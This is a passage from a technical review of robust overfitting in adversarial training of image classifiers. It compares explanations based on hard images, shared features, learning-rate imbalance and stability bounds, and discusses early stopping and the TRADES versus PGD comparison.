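Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define an easy image. Liu and colleagues used the average loss over the run, while Yu and colleagues used the loss at the moment of training. A hard image that the network memorises late has a high average loss but a low current loss by the end. Leaving out images with a low current loss would therefore also stop the network from fully memorising the hard ones. One of Yu and colleagues' results fits this reading, because most of the harm came from images whose loss became low only after epoch 100, and little came from images that had a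 low loss before then.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) gives some further support. It found that adding temporal ensembling to Yu and colleagues' method, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on low-loss images, did not make the network more robust. With Yu and colleagues' method alone, the network gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on the training data at epoch 200. The two remedies probably overlap because both stop the network from becoming too confident.

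The evidence conflicts on whether memorising hard images causes the decline. If it does, leaving out high-loss images should reduce the decline, but Yu and colleagues still saw a clear one when they did this. Dong, Xu and colleagues used co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each picks out images with apparently clean labels for the other. With this method, the decline under PGD-10 was only 0.75 points, compared with 7.72 for ordinary PGD training. The two experiments chose images in different ways and at different times, and neither team tested which difference mattered.

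Liu and colleagues also offer a theory of why fitting hard images hurts. They proved a lower bound on how steeply a network's output must change with its input. The bound rises as the training loss falls and is higher for images with uncertain labels. When the output is steeper, an attacker can change it more with the same small perturbation. Their measurements are consistent with the theory. The estimated steepest slope was 39 times as high for a network trained on the hardest images as for one trained on the easiest. But this estimate is an upper limit on the slope, while the theorem gives a lower limit, so neither establishes the actual value.

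### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose a third kind of explanation, in which the network first learns cross-class features, such as wheels, and later drops them. Wheels help the network tell a car from a frog, though not from a truck, so losing them makes it easier to fool.

A network's last layer computes each class score as a sum of features multiplied by weights. To measure how much classes share features, they averaged these products for each class over attacked test images, then computed the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. A high cosine means that the two classes rely on many of the same features. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, this overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk substantially by the end. When the network learned from another network's probabilities instead of one-hot labels, the overlap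 hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints.

Wei and colleagues attribute the change to the one-hot label. Wheels raise the truck score of a car image, and once the loss is low, they argue, the network can reduce it further only by suppressing that score. This argument is incomplete because if wheels raise the car and truck scores equally, they leave the difference between those scores unchanged and lower the probability of the other eight classes, so they can't increase the loss on the car. Something else must cause the network to drop them, such as an attack that exploits the shared feature or a penalty on large weights. Wei and colleagues also have a theoretical model in which stronger attacks make shared features harder to keep.

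Overlap and robustness fall together in the measurements, but this does not show that one causes the other. A direct test would preserve the shared features without changing the labels or limiting the network's confidence.

### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

The strongest experiments on individual images come from research on adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher network's probabilities. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same design, with six methods and ten random seeds per method. They attacked the CIFAR-10 training images using each network's most robust checkpoint, and called an image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack.

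For ResNet-18, the number of unlearnable images among the 50,000 grew quickly with the radius:

| Radius | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 |
| 4/255 | 642 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 |

At 8/255, the number was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a wide residual network. A large enough network can therefore classify most of these images robustly, but a small one can't.

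Lee and Chung next built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. The more unlearnable images they added, the worse robust overfitting became under PGD training. This is better evidence than the loss on hard images in a normal run, because the researchers controlled how many unlearnable images were in the training set.

They also gave the unlearnable images random labels. The network still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on them, and robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did much more damage. So the network seems to gain almost nothing from the correct labels of unlearnable images, and fits these images by memorising incidental details.

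The choice of teacher matters for the same reason. A confident teacher trains the student to make confident predictions even on images it can't learn robustly, which a less confident teacher avoids. Lee and Chung compared one teacher of each kind across five distillation methods. Between their best and last checkpoints, students lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy with the confident teacher and 0.53 with the other. The confident teacher was itself more robust, at 66.10% under AutoAttack against less than 58%, but its students ended at 40.68%, compared with 50.59% for the other teacher's students.

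A theorem describes how this could happen in a two-layer network that can use one robust feature but not another. If every training example has the usable feature, robust test error approaches zero. If a few examples have only the other feature, ordinary adversarial training makes the network memorise their noise, and robust test error stays at about one half or more. However, the proof assumes that the attacker can change only the part of the input that contains the robust feature during training, but can change everything at test time. The network is therefore never trained against attacks on the noise it has memorised, which makes this failure easier to produce.

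Lee and Chung also tracked individual test images. With PGD training of ResNet-18, 10.21% of test images withstood a 20-step attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last, while 3.30% did the reverse, a net loss of about 7 points. The last network still classified more than 95% of the newly vulnerable images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them dropped quickly as the attack radius grew, because its decision boundary had moved closer to them.

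### Where the explanations predict different results

Most of these accounts are compatible. A hard image can be one that lies near a class boundary, has an unsuitable one-hot label and depends on a feature that a small network can't use. Memorising it late in training would give it a low loss, and could also push the network away from features that classes share. Softer labels should help under most of the accounts, so their success is little evidence for one account over another.

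In the random-label experiment, shuffling the labels of all 5,217 unlearnable images made about nine in ten labels wrong, but robust test accuracy hardly changed. If the damage depended on the number of wrong labels, accuracy should have fallen much further. For these images, whether the model fits a label seems to matter more than whether the label is right. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a University of Sydney thesis, likewise attributes robust overfitting to the natural images, whereas Dong, Liu and Shang attribute it to the attack.

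The number of unlearnable images alone makes it hard to explain how robust overfitting varies with network size. Wide networks have far fewer of these images than ResNet-18, yet the wide network that Rice and colleagues trained lost 8.2 points, about as much as ResNet-18 lost in the experiments by Dong, Xu and colleagues. The smallest network in the 1,000-epoch experiment had no decline, although small networks should have the most unlearnable images. To overfit, a network probably also needs enough spare capacity to memorise the images it can't learn.

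A problem with only two classes would test the account based on shared features, because a feature that both classes share can't help separate them, so losing it shouldn't reduce accuracy. In Lee and Chung's two-class simulation, robust test accuracy still collapsed as robust training accuracy reached 100%. Lost shared features can't explain that collapse, but the simulation used artificial data and a network designed so that it couldn't detect one feature. The same test on two classes of photographs would be more convincing.

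## Does the training process itself cause robust overfitting?

Robust test accuracy usually falls only in the later part of a training run, even though the training images and their labels stay the same throughout. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in things that change during training, such as the learning rate, the weights and how often the attack succeeds. Two observations help test their explanations: the decline still occurs when the learning rate falls smoothly instead of in sudden cuts, and a larger training set tends to reduce it.

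### An imbalance between trainer and attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which perturbs the images. The attacker's settings stay the same throughout the run, usually ten PGD steps at a radius of 8/255, while the trainer's strength depends on the learning rate. At a high rate, the updates are too coarse to fit the details of individual examples. After the learning rate drops, smaller updates let the network form complicated decision boundaries around the training images, and the attack on those images mostly stops working.

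The team trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy stayed roughly level and no robust overfitting appeared. Whenever they cut the rate, robust overfitting began immediately. With the usual tenfold cuts after 100 and 150 epochs, robust training accuracy eventually reached 94.67%. Cosine and linear schedules only delayed the decline in robust accuracy until about epoch 130, which fits the account because these schedules also end at a low learning rate.

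Robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate, though, as Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs already suggested. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) kept the rate at 0.01 throughout on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and robust test accuracy still fell late in training.

### How memorising one attack could help another

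Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to non-robust features, which are useful patterns that an allowed perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack adds such cat patterns to a picture of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the learning rate falls, the network memorises the attacked picture as a dog and so learns to treat some cat patterns as evidence for "dog". An attacker can then make the network classify a new picture of a cat as a dog by strengthening those cat patterns. They should be easy to find because the attacker starts from a picture of a cat.

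To check the memorisation directly, the team attacked the network's training images at epoch 60, using a radius of 16/255, and kept the attacked images that it misclassified. From epoch 150 onwards, the network classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had fallen, but fewer than 25% if it had stayed high. This improvement did not extend to test images.

A more distinctive prediction of this account is that if attacks on training images often turn dogs into cats before the learning rate is cut, attacks on test images should turn cats into dogs more often afterward. Across all pairs of classes, the team found a correlation of this kind that grew after the cut, and almost none when the learning rate stayed constant. The table of errors between classes also became more symmetric. The spectral norm of the difference between this table and its transpose, which is zero for perfect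 symmetry, fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 after epoch 200.

These two results are not independent. If errors become more symmetric for any reason, the frequency of the rarer direction in each pair must move closer to that of the more common one, which would also produce a correlation. Still, explanations based on wrong labels or hard images don't obviously predict the symmetry.

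The team also tried to cause the damage deliberately by adding weak non-robust patterns, of at most 4/255, to the training images and training for ten more epochs from epoch 100. Stronger patterns reduced robust test accuracy more, and the harm was much greater when the learning rate was cut. This experiment supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly, because that mechanism involves patterns from the wrong class. The team made its patterns by lowering the loss, so the patterns pointed to each image's correct class.

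### Changing the strength of each side

If an imbalance between the trainer and the attack causes the decline, changing the strength of either should change its size. Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger factors gave a larger decline. They also varied the attack from none at all to 25 steps at 20/255. The decline grew as the attack radius increased to about 10/255, then shrank. They argue that a weak attack produces few non-robust features to memorise, while a very strong one produces examples that the trainer can't fit even at a low learning rate.

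The shrinkage at large radii is hard to interpret by itself, since Wei and colleagues' networks lost about the same share of their best robust accuracy at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. A cleaner experiment kept the test radius at 8/255 and strengthened the training attack only after the learning rate fell. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for PreActResNet-18 with weight averaging:

| Training radius after the cut | PGD steps | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, final | Fall |
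|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10 | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| 10/255 | 12 | 80.66% | 50.89% | 46.13% | 4.76 |
| 12/255 | 15 | 78.17% | 50.99% | 47.66% | 3.33 |
| 14/255 | 17 | 73.92% | 50.28% | 48.53% | 1.75 |
| 16/255 | 20 | 69.51% | 49.58% | 48.53% | 1.05 |

Here the loss also shrinks as a proportion of the best robust accuracy, from 12% to 2%. But the strongest attack lowers clean accuracy by 14 points, and the best robust accuracy stops improving at attack strengths above 12/255.

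A smaller cut in the learning rate works at least as well. These runs also use weight averaging and the ordinary training attack:

| Learning rate divided by | Robust, best | Robust, final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| 4 | 50.38% | 46.95% | 3.43 |
| 1.5 | 50.81% | 50.58% | 0.23 |
| 1.3 | 50.80% | 50.75% | 0.05 |

This comparison is the most direct evidence for the role of the learning rate, because nothing else differs between the rows. If the rate is divided by 1.5 at both cuts, it ends at about 0.044, compared with 0.001 for the usual factor of ten. The higher rate lowers final clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.39%. The best robust accuracy doesn't fall here, probably because averaging the weights removes much of the noise that the higher rate leaves in them.

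The third remedy adds a term to the loss that keeps the network close to its own running average:

CE(f_θ(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(f_θ(x + δ), f_φ(x + δ))

Here θ is the current weights and φ is their running average. The averaged network is less prone to sudden changes, so matching its outputs helps keep the current network from fitting individual examples too closely. With the usual tenfold cuts, this term reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 6.06 to 1.58 points.

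ReBAT, the team's final method, combines this term with a smaller cut in the learning rate. ReBAT++ also raises the training radius to 10/255 after the cut. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best and final checkpoints:

| Training method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Wide network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% to 42.31% | 51.94% to 45.87% | 24.84% to 19.80% |
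| ReBAT | 51.13% to 51.22% | 54.78% to 54.80% | 27.60% to 27.29% |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49% to 51.39% | 54.80% to 54.91% | 27.49% to 27.33% |

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, final clean accuracy was 84.67% for PGD, 81.91% for ReBAT and 78.85% for ReBAT++, so the extra robustness of ReBAT++ comes with a large loss of clean accuracy.

ReBAT takes only 3% longer per epoch than PGD training, but it reached its best checkpoint after about 170 epochs, compared with 110 for PGD training. Reaching that checkpoint therefore takes about 60% more compute than running PGD training to its own best checkpoint. With CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, extending ReBAT training from 200 to 500 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%.

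The remedies also limit memorisation. At epoch 200, robust training accuracy was about 65% with ReBAT and over 80% with PGD. The remedies' success therefore fits any explanation in which late memorisation causes robust overfitting, including those based on labels or hard images.

One result suggests that the trainer's strength matters separately from the number of hard images. With ordinary PGD training, the small network MobileNet-V2 lost only 0.74 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, although Lee and Chung found far more unlearnable images for it than for ResNet-18.

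The imbalance account is also compatible with the effect of extra data, since a larger training set should be harder to memorise. But Wang and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, and they give no formula for when the balance breaks.

### Stability, and why the worst case reduces it

Xiao and colleagues analyze the question mathematically using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example. A training algorithm is uniformly stable to within s if replacing any one training example changes the resulting model's expected loss on any given image by at most s. The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then also at most s, because a model that hardly depends on whether it trained on an image can't do much better on training images than on new ones.

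For ordinary training, an earlier result limits the gap to 2L²αT/n, where α is the learning rate, T is the number of updates, n is the number of training examples, and L is the steepest slope of the loss as the weights change. The result assumes that the loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and smooth, so its gradient changes gradually as the weights move. Under these assumptions, a small enough update on the same example doesn't push the two runs' weights further apart. The weights separate only when the runs process the example that differs, which happens about once in every n updates.

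The worst-case loss isn't smooth, because its gradient jumps at the kinks where a different perturbation becomes the worst. Xiao and colleagues limited the size of this jump. Two allowed perturbations are at most 2ε apart. If the weight gradient changes by at most L_z for each unit of distance between two images, the jump is at most η = 2L_z ε. Two runs can therefore move apart by up to αη at every update, even while they process the same examples. Over T updates, this gives

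gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) αT

The added part of the bound grows in proportion to εT. Xiao and colleagues also proved that, in some problems, the distance between the two runs' weights grows at least in proportion to ε√T. Quadrupling the number of updates doubles ε√T and quadruples εT.

Early in training, the main source of error is that the weights are still far from the best ones. A standard bound on this part of the error is D²/(αT) + L²α, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Adding it to the gap gives a bound on the total that first falls and then rises as training continues. The bound is lowest when

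αT = D / √(Lη + 2L²/n)

For example, suppose L = D = 1 and n = 50,000. Without an attack, the best value of αT is about 158. With η = 0.01, it is about 10, so training should stop about 16 times sooner.

This agrees with the fact that early stopping matters much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. But the result is only an upper bound, and the actual error may behave differently. The bound also assumes convexity, which doesn't hold for deep networks. Xiao and colleagues have a similar bound that doesn't assume convexity, but it only applies when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates so far.

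The bound poorly explains the timing of robust overfitting. It depends on the sum of the learning rates over all updates. With the usual schedule, about 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs, before robust test accuracy starts to decline. With a cosine schedule from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs, about 93% comes from the first 130 epochs, and Wang and colleagues saw the decline start at roughly epoch 130. The bound allows for a decline under a smooth schedule, but it grows more slowly as the learning rate falls, which is when the measured gap between training and test robustness widens fastest.

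The bound also does not explain the effect of extra data. Only the term 2L/n shrinks as the training set grows. In the numerical example, even an infinitely large training set would leave the best value of αT at 10.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments with a constant learning rate support part of the theory. At radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster when the radius was larger. The fall was closer to proportional to T at small radii and closer to proportional to √T at large ones, a difference the theory doesn't explain.

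They also proved that averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap. Wang and colleagues used a running average that counts recent updates more heavily, so their experiment isn't an exact test of this result. Averaging raised robust accuracy but did not reduce the decline, which was 6.06 points with averaging and 5.20 without.

Later work has extended the analysis but kept its main limits. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages over training sets instead of taking the worst case, so its bounds depend on the data distribution. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed studied decentralised training, in which several learners work together over a network, in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025). Their bound also grows with the radius and the number of steps, but it again assumes a convex loss, and they tested it on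 logistic regression.

### Exact learning curves for simple models

Other theorists follow the weights through training instead of bounding the final gap. They usually have to simplify the problem because the objective is nested, as *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* notes. Many use linear models, for which the worst perturbation has a formula. Others study "lazy" training, in which a network's weights stay so close to their starting values that it behaves almost like a linear model. But a 2022 proof showed that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to attack, so this simplification leaves out much of what makes adversarial training work.

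Gu and Guo (2021), in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, approximated adversarial training at a low learning rate by a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with random noise. Compared with ordinary training, this path favours weights that make the loss less sensitive to changes in the image, which helps explain why adversarial training makes a network robust. However, their version applies one perturbation to a whole batch and replaces the strict limit on its size with a penalty. Their analysis also covers only the training loss, not the gap in performance between training and test images.

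*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) derives exact learning curves for ℓ2 attacks on models whose output depends on the input a only through one weighted sum, w · a. The inputs come from two Gaussian distributions, every update uses a new example, and the attacker always finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss. An attack of radius ε can shift w · a by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the model's error on an example is r, the worst-case squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖w‖)².

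As the number of input values grows, random differences between runs average out and the loss follows a system of differential equations. For squared error with a single Gaussian cloud, adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training with a learning rate and a penalty on large weights that both change during training. Sabelli also proved that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, unlike in ordinary least squares without label noise. This is probably because attacked examples have some loss even at the best weights, so each update keeps disturbing them.

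Robust overfitting can't occur in this model because each example appears only once, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. This is consistent with extra data being helpful, but only because the model assumes an unlimited supply of it. The results still show that the learning rate can matter in adversarial training for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

### Learning the signal first and the noise later

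A network can classify new clean images well and attacked training images almost perfectly, yet fail on attacked new images. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) shows that this takes little extra capacity. The network acts as an ordinary classifier except within the attack radius of each training image, where it returns that image's stored label. If the two classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, regions with different labels never overlap.

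For N training images with D values each, the modified classifier needs only about N × D extra parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. On CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million. If the classifier must also be robust on new images, the number of parameters it needs can grow exponentially with D. But that result holds for a specially constructed data distribution, so it doesn't show that photographs require that many parameters.

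Li and Li then proved that gradient descent finds a solution of this kind in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a fixed signal, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the rest contain random noise. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network with a smoother activation than ReLU. During training, the attacker can remove almost all of the signal but can't change the noise. Training then goes through three phases:

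1. The network quickly learns part of the signal, which is enough to classify clean inputs.
2. Progress on the signal almost stops, because the attack leaves so little of it in the training examples.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training example until it classifies the attacked versions correctly.

At the end, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, but robust test error is at least about one half.

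The order of the phases resembles robust overfitting, with useful learning first and memorisation later. The number of updates needed to memorise the noise grows in proportion to the dataset size N, which is consistent with extra data helping. This prediction is weaker for small-batch training, where a larger dataset also means more updates per epoch, so memorisation may not take more epochs.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the decline. It describes only the end of training, so it doesn't show that robust test accuracy was ever higher. It also assumes a very low, constant learning rate. Memorisation therefore doesn't depend on a sudden cut in the learning rate, which agrees with the results for smooth schedules, but the theorem can't explain why a rate of 0.1 seems to prevent the decline.

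Li and Li's simulation shows the memorisation. The network reached 100% robust accuracy on 20 training examples, but on test data it had 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy. However, the signal's length and the attack radius were both 10, so the attacker could erase the signal, and no classifier could have had more than 50% robust accuracy on this data.

### When fitting the training data does no harm

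In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a theorem on vision transformers that assumes similar data, with one signal patch among patches of Gaussian noise, but has a more hopeful conclusion. Their network has a self-attention layer, which sets the weight of each patch, followed by a fixed linear layer. The attacker can move every patch by up to τ and always finds the exact worst case.

The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of values in a patch. Overfitting is harmless in two cases:

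- If τ is small compared with ‖μ‖ and N · SNR² is at least some constant, the attention layer learns to favour the signal.
- If τ is larger but still below about ‖μ‖, the attack keeps the attention nearly uniform and the network acts like a linear model. N · SNR² then has to be larger, in inverse proportion to the target training loss.

In both cases, the robust training loss reaches its target, and for some constant C,

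robust test error ≤ exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

Setting τ = 0 gives the bound on clean test error. If that bound is 0.03%, an attack with τ equal to half of ‖μ‖ raises it to about 14%. Overfitting becomes harmful with still larger perturbations.

The conditions on N · SNR² are consistent with the benefit of extra data, since four times as many examples can make up for a signal half as strong. The contrast with Li and Li's result is probably due largely to their stronger attack, which removes almost all of the signal.

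Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their theory, but their proof requires d to be much larger than N². For CIFAR-10, N² is 2.5 billion, while a whole image has only 3,072 values. The proof therefore applies to datasets with far fewer or far larger images than those on which researchers have measured robust overfitting.

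## How is training stopped early, and what does that recover?

No theory yet predicts which epoch of an adversarial training run will give the most robust network, so practitioners measure robustness during training and keep the best checkpoint they find. This recovers the robustness lost to overfitting later in the run. Early stopping can also mean ending the run early to save compute, but many researchers train to the end of the schedule and then go back to the best checkpoint.

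### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside some of the labelled training images as a validation set, and never train on them.
2. After each epoch, attack these images with PGD at the training radius and record the share that the network still classifies correctly.
3. If the score is the highest so far, save the weights in place of the previous best checkpoint.
4. End the run when the score has gone a chosen number of epochs without improving. This number is the patience.
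5. Attack the saved network on the test set, once, with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, held out the first 1,024 and attacked them with 40-step PGD after every epoch. The held-out images should also be kept out of anything else that influences the network. Wang and colleagues trained some of their networks with added synthetic images from a generator that had probably trained on all 50,000 images, so some information about the validation images may have reached the classifier.

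### Why clean accuracy is the wrong signal

Measuring clean validation accuracy takes only one forward pass per image, but clean accuracy often keeps improving while robustness declines. In the 110-epoch run that Rice and colleagues logged, choosing the last checkpoint for its lower clean error would have reduced robustness by 4.5 points.

Clean and robust accuracy can fall together. When Wang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with TRADES for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, clean accuracy fell from 84.41% at the most robust checkpoint, epoch 86, to 82.18% at the end. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.57% to 44.89%. Early stopping recovered almost 10 points of robust accuracy and about 2 points of clean accuracy in that run.

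Robust accuracy on the training images doesn't help either, because it rises throughout the decline. It can reveal catastrophic overfitting, though. Wong and colleagues pointed out that a PGD attack on a single training batch is enough to detect it, since the network loses its robustness on training images too.

### Are 1,000 images enough?

Rice and colleagues tested validation-based early stopping with PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The checkpoint that did best on the 1,000 validation images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run, chosen using the test set. Both had a clean error of 18.2%. Stopping early based on the validation set therefore recovered nearly all the robustness available in that run.

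This may seem surprising, because 1,000 images give a rough estimate of robust error. If the true error is p, the standard error of an estimate from n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.469 × 0.531/1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 3 points either way, and halving it would take four times as many images.

Choosing a checkpoint only requires comparing errors, however, and every checkpoint faces the same images. If the sample happens to contain many hard images, all the checkpoints score worse and their order hardly changes. Only images that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If a is the share that only the first gets right and b the share that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference is

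√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

Suppose two checkpoints are tested on the same 1,000 images, disagree on 10% of them and have similar error rates. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.0 point, compared with 2.2 points if each checkpoint had its own 1,000 images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports that, for ResNet-18, 10.2% of test images withstood an attack only at the best checkpoint and 3.3% only at the last. On 1,000 images, the standard error of that 6.9-point difference would be 1.1 points, so a decline of this size would be easy to see.

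The validation set can't reliably separate checkpoints that differ by a few tenths of a point, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference to robustness. The selected checkpoint's validation score slightly overestimates its robustness because it is the highest of many noisy scores, so the final figure should come from the test set.

### The TRADES comparison

TRADES became a leading method largely because of one CIFAR-10 result, a robust error of 43.4% under 20-step PGD. Mądry's released network had a robust error of 53.0% under the same kind of attack. Most readers attributed the difference of almost 10 points to the new loss.

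Rice and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on when training stopped. The TRADES code cuts the learning rate after 75 epochs and ends after 76. When they ran the same code on a 200-epoch schedule, robust error rose to 50.6% by the end. They then gave PGD training the same advantage, by keeping its best checkpoint:

| Network | Robust error, 20-step attack from TRADES | Robust error, Rice and colleagues' attack |
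|---|---|---|
| TRADES, as published | 43.4% | – |
| TRADES, rerun, best checkpoint | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| PGD training, best checkpoint | 42.3% | 43.2% |

PGD training did slightly better than TRADES under both attacks. Rice and colleagues describe the architectures as identical, with 28 layers, but the published TRADES network had 34, which should, if anything, have helped TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains from nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training.

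*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) identified another flaw in the comparison. TRADES had already used early stopping, so early stopping alone could not explain why PGD training overtook it. Even the last checkpoint of the new PGD run was more robust than Mądry's network. Pang, Yang and colleagues checked the code and found differences in several minor settings, most importantly weight decay, which sets how strongly training penalises large weights. TRADES used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training.

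Pang and colleagues retrained both methods with each value, on the same 34-layer network and with the other settings matched. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES is ahead again, by 2.2 points in the first row and 1.6 in the second. Part of this lead comes at the expense of clean accuracy, which is about 2 points lower. Raising the weight decay improved each method by about 3 points, more than switching methods did. PGD training with the higher weight decay also beats TRADES with the lower one, which probably explains much of the earlier result.

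The original 10-point lead therefore combined the effects of the loss, the stopping time and other training settings. A fair comparison needs the same settings and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Also reporting the last checkpoint helps show whether a method looks better at the end of training only because its robust accuracy declined less.

Of the 21 training recipes that Pang and colleagues tabulated, only TRADES and the one from Rice and colleagues stopped training early. The others ran for 30 to 300 epochs. Some of these ended soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which has much the same effect as early stopping even if nobody intended it. One recipe cut the rate after 100 epochs and ended after 110, but another cut it after 60 and continued to 200.

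### What choosing on the test set leaks

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest test error favours checkpoints that happen to suit the test images, so the reported error is too low on average. The effect seems small for a single run. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the checkpoint chosen on the test set scored only 0.2 points better than the one chosen on validation images, and they found no sign of substantial overfitting to the test set. But rival methods often differ by less than a point, and researchers may also use the test set to tune other settings. If a team tries ten versions of its own method and one of the baseline, then reports the best test score of each, its own method gets ten times as many chances of a lucky score.

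Researchers have continued to select checkpoints on test data since then. Debenedetti and colleagues chose the checkpoint for each of their 320 models using 40-step PGD on a subset of the test images, then scored it with AutoAttack. Using a different attack for selection limits overfitting to AutoAttack, as they intended, but it doesn't prevent overfitting to the images. Since all 320 checkpoints were chosen this way, the selection should affect the models' ranking less than their absolute scores.

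### What it costs and what it saves

Attacking one validation image with ten steps and classifying the result takes about as much compute as 21 forward passes, 20 for the attack and 1 for the classification. Training on one image with ten-step PGD takes about 23. Checking 1,000 validation images after an epoch of training on the other 49,000 therefore adds about 1.9% to the compute. Using a 40-step attack instead would add about 7%, and using the ten-step attack on 10,000 images would add about 19%.

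Long attacks can also end sooner without becoming weaker. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) proposes ending the attack on an image once PGD starts to cycle. With a fixed step size and fixed weights, each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will keep repeating the same path. Stopping there gives exactly the same robustness estimate as the full attack. The method should help most with attacks of hundreds or thousands of steps, since a ten-step attack has little time to cycle.

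Ending the run early can save far more compute than validation uses. In a 200-epoch run with the first learning rate cut after 100 epochs, the best checkpoint comes shortly after the cut, so stopping there would save almost half the compute. The actual saving is smaller, because recognising the peak requires training past it. If the peak comes at epoch 105, a patience of 10 epochs ends the run at epoch 115 and saves 42.5% of the training. With ten-step PGD, the 85 epochs saved would take as much compute as about 650 epochs of ordinary training. A patience of 20 epochs would reduce the saving to 37.5%.

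A longer patience is safer because robust error rises slowly compared with the noise in measuring it. In the logged 110-epoch run, it rose by only 1.9 points in the 20 epochs after the best checkpoint. Comparisons on 1,000 images have a standard error of about 1 point, so it takes roughly 20 epochs to be confident that the rise is real. A rule with a patience of two or three epochs could easily stop training because of a random fluctuation.

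The count of epochs without improvement should also start only after the learning rate has fallen. Robust accuracy can stay level for dozens of epochs while the learning rate is high, so a patience rule that starts counting earlier might end the run before the learning rate cut that brings the largest improvement.

Researchers who also want to report the last checkpoint have to finish the run, so they get the extra robustness but save no compute.

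### When the chosen checkpoint is a poor one

A weak validation attack can lead to a poor choice of checkpoint. Validating with FGSM, for example, would have missed the sudden collapse described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* and might have favoured the collapsed network.

Accuracy under ten-step PGD can also be misleading. Pang and colleagues compared standard PGD training with a method that cuts the training attack short on some images. One version of that method had almost the same accuracy as standard training under ten-step PGD (53.22% against 53.58%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (46.04% against 48.51%). Checkpoints from a single run may differ less than these training methods do in how they respond to the two attacks, but gradient masking can appear partway through a TRADES run and raise accuracy under PGD while real robustness falls.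 A safeguard that takes little compute is to save several of the best checkpoints and run AutoAttack on the validation images for those alone.

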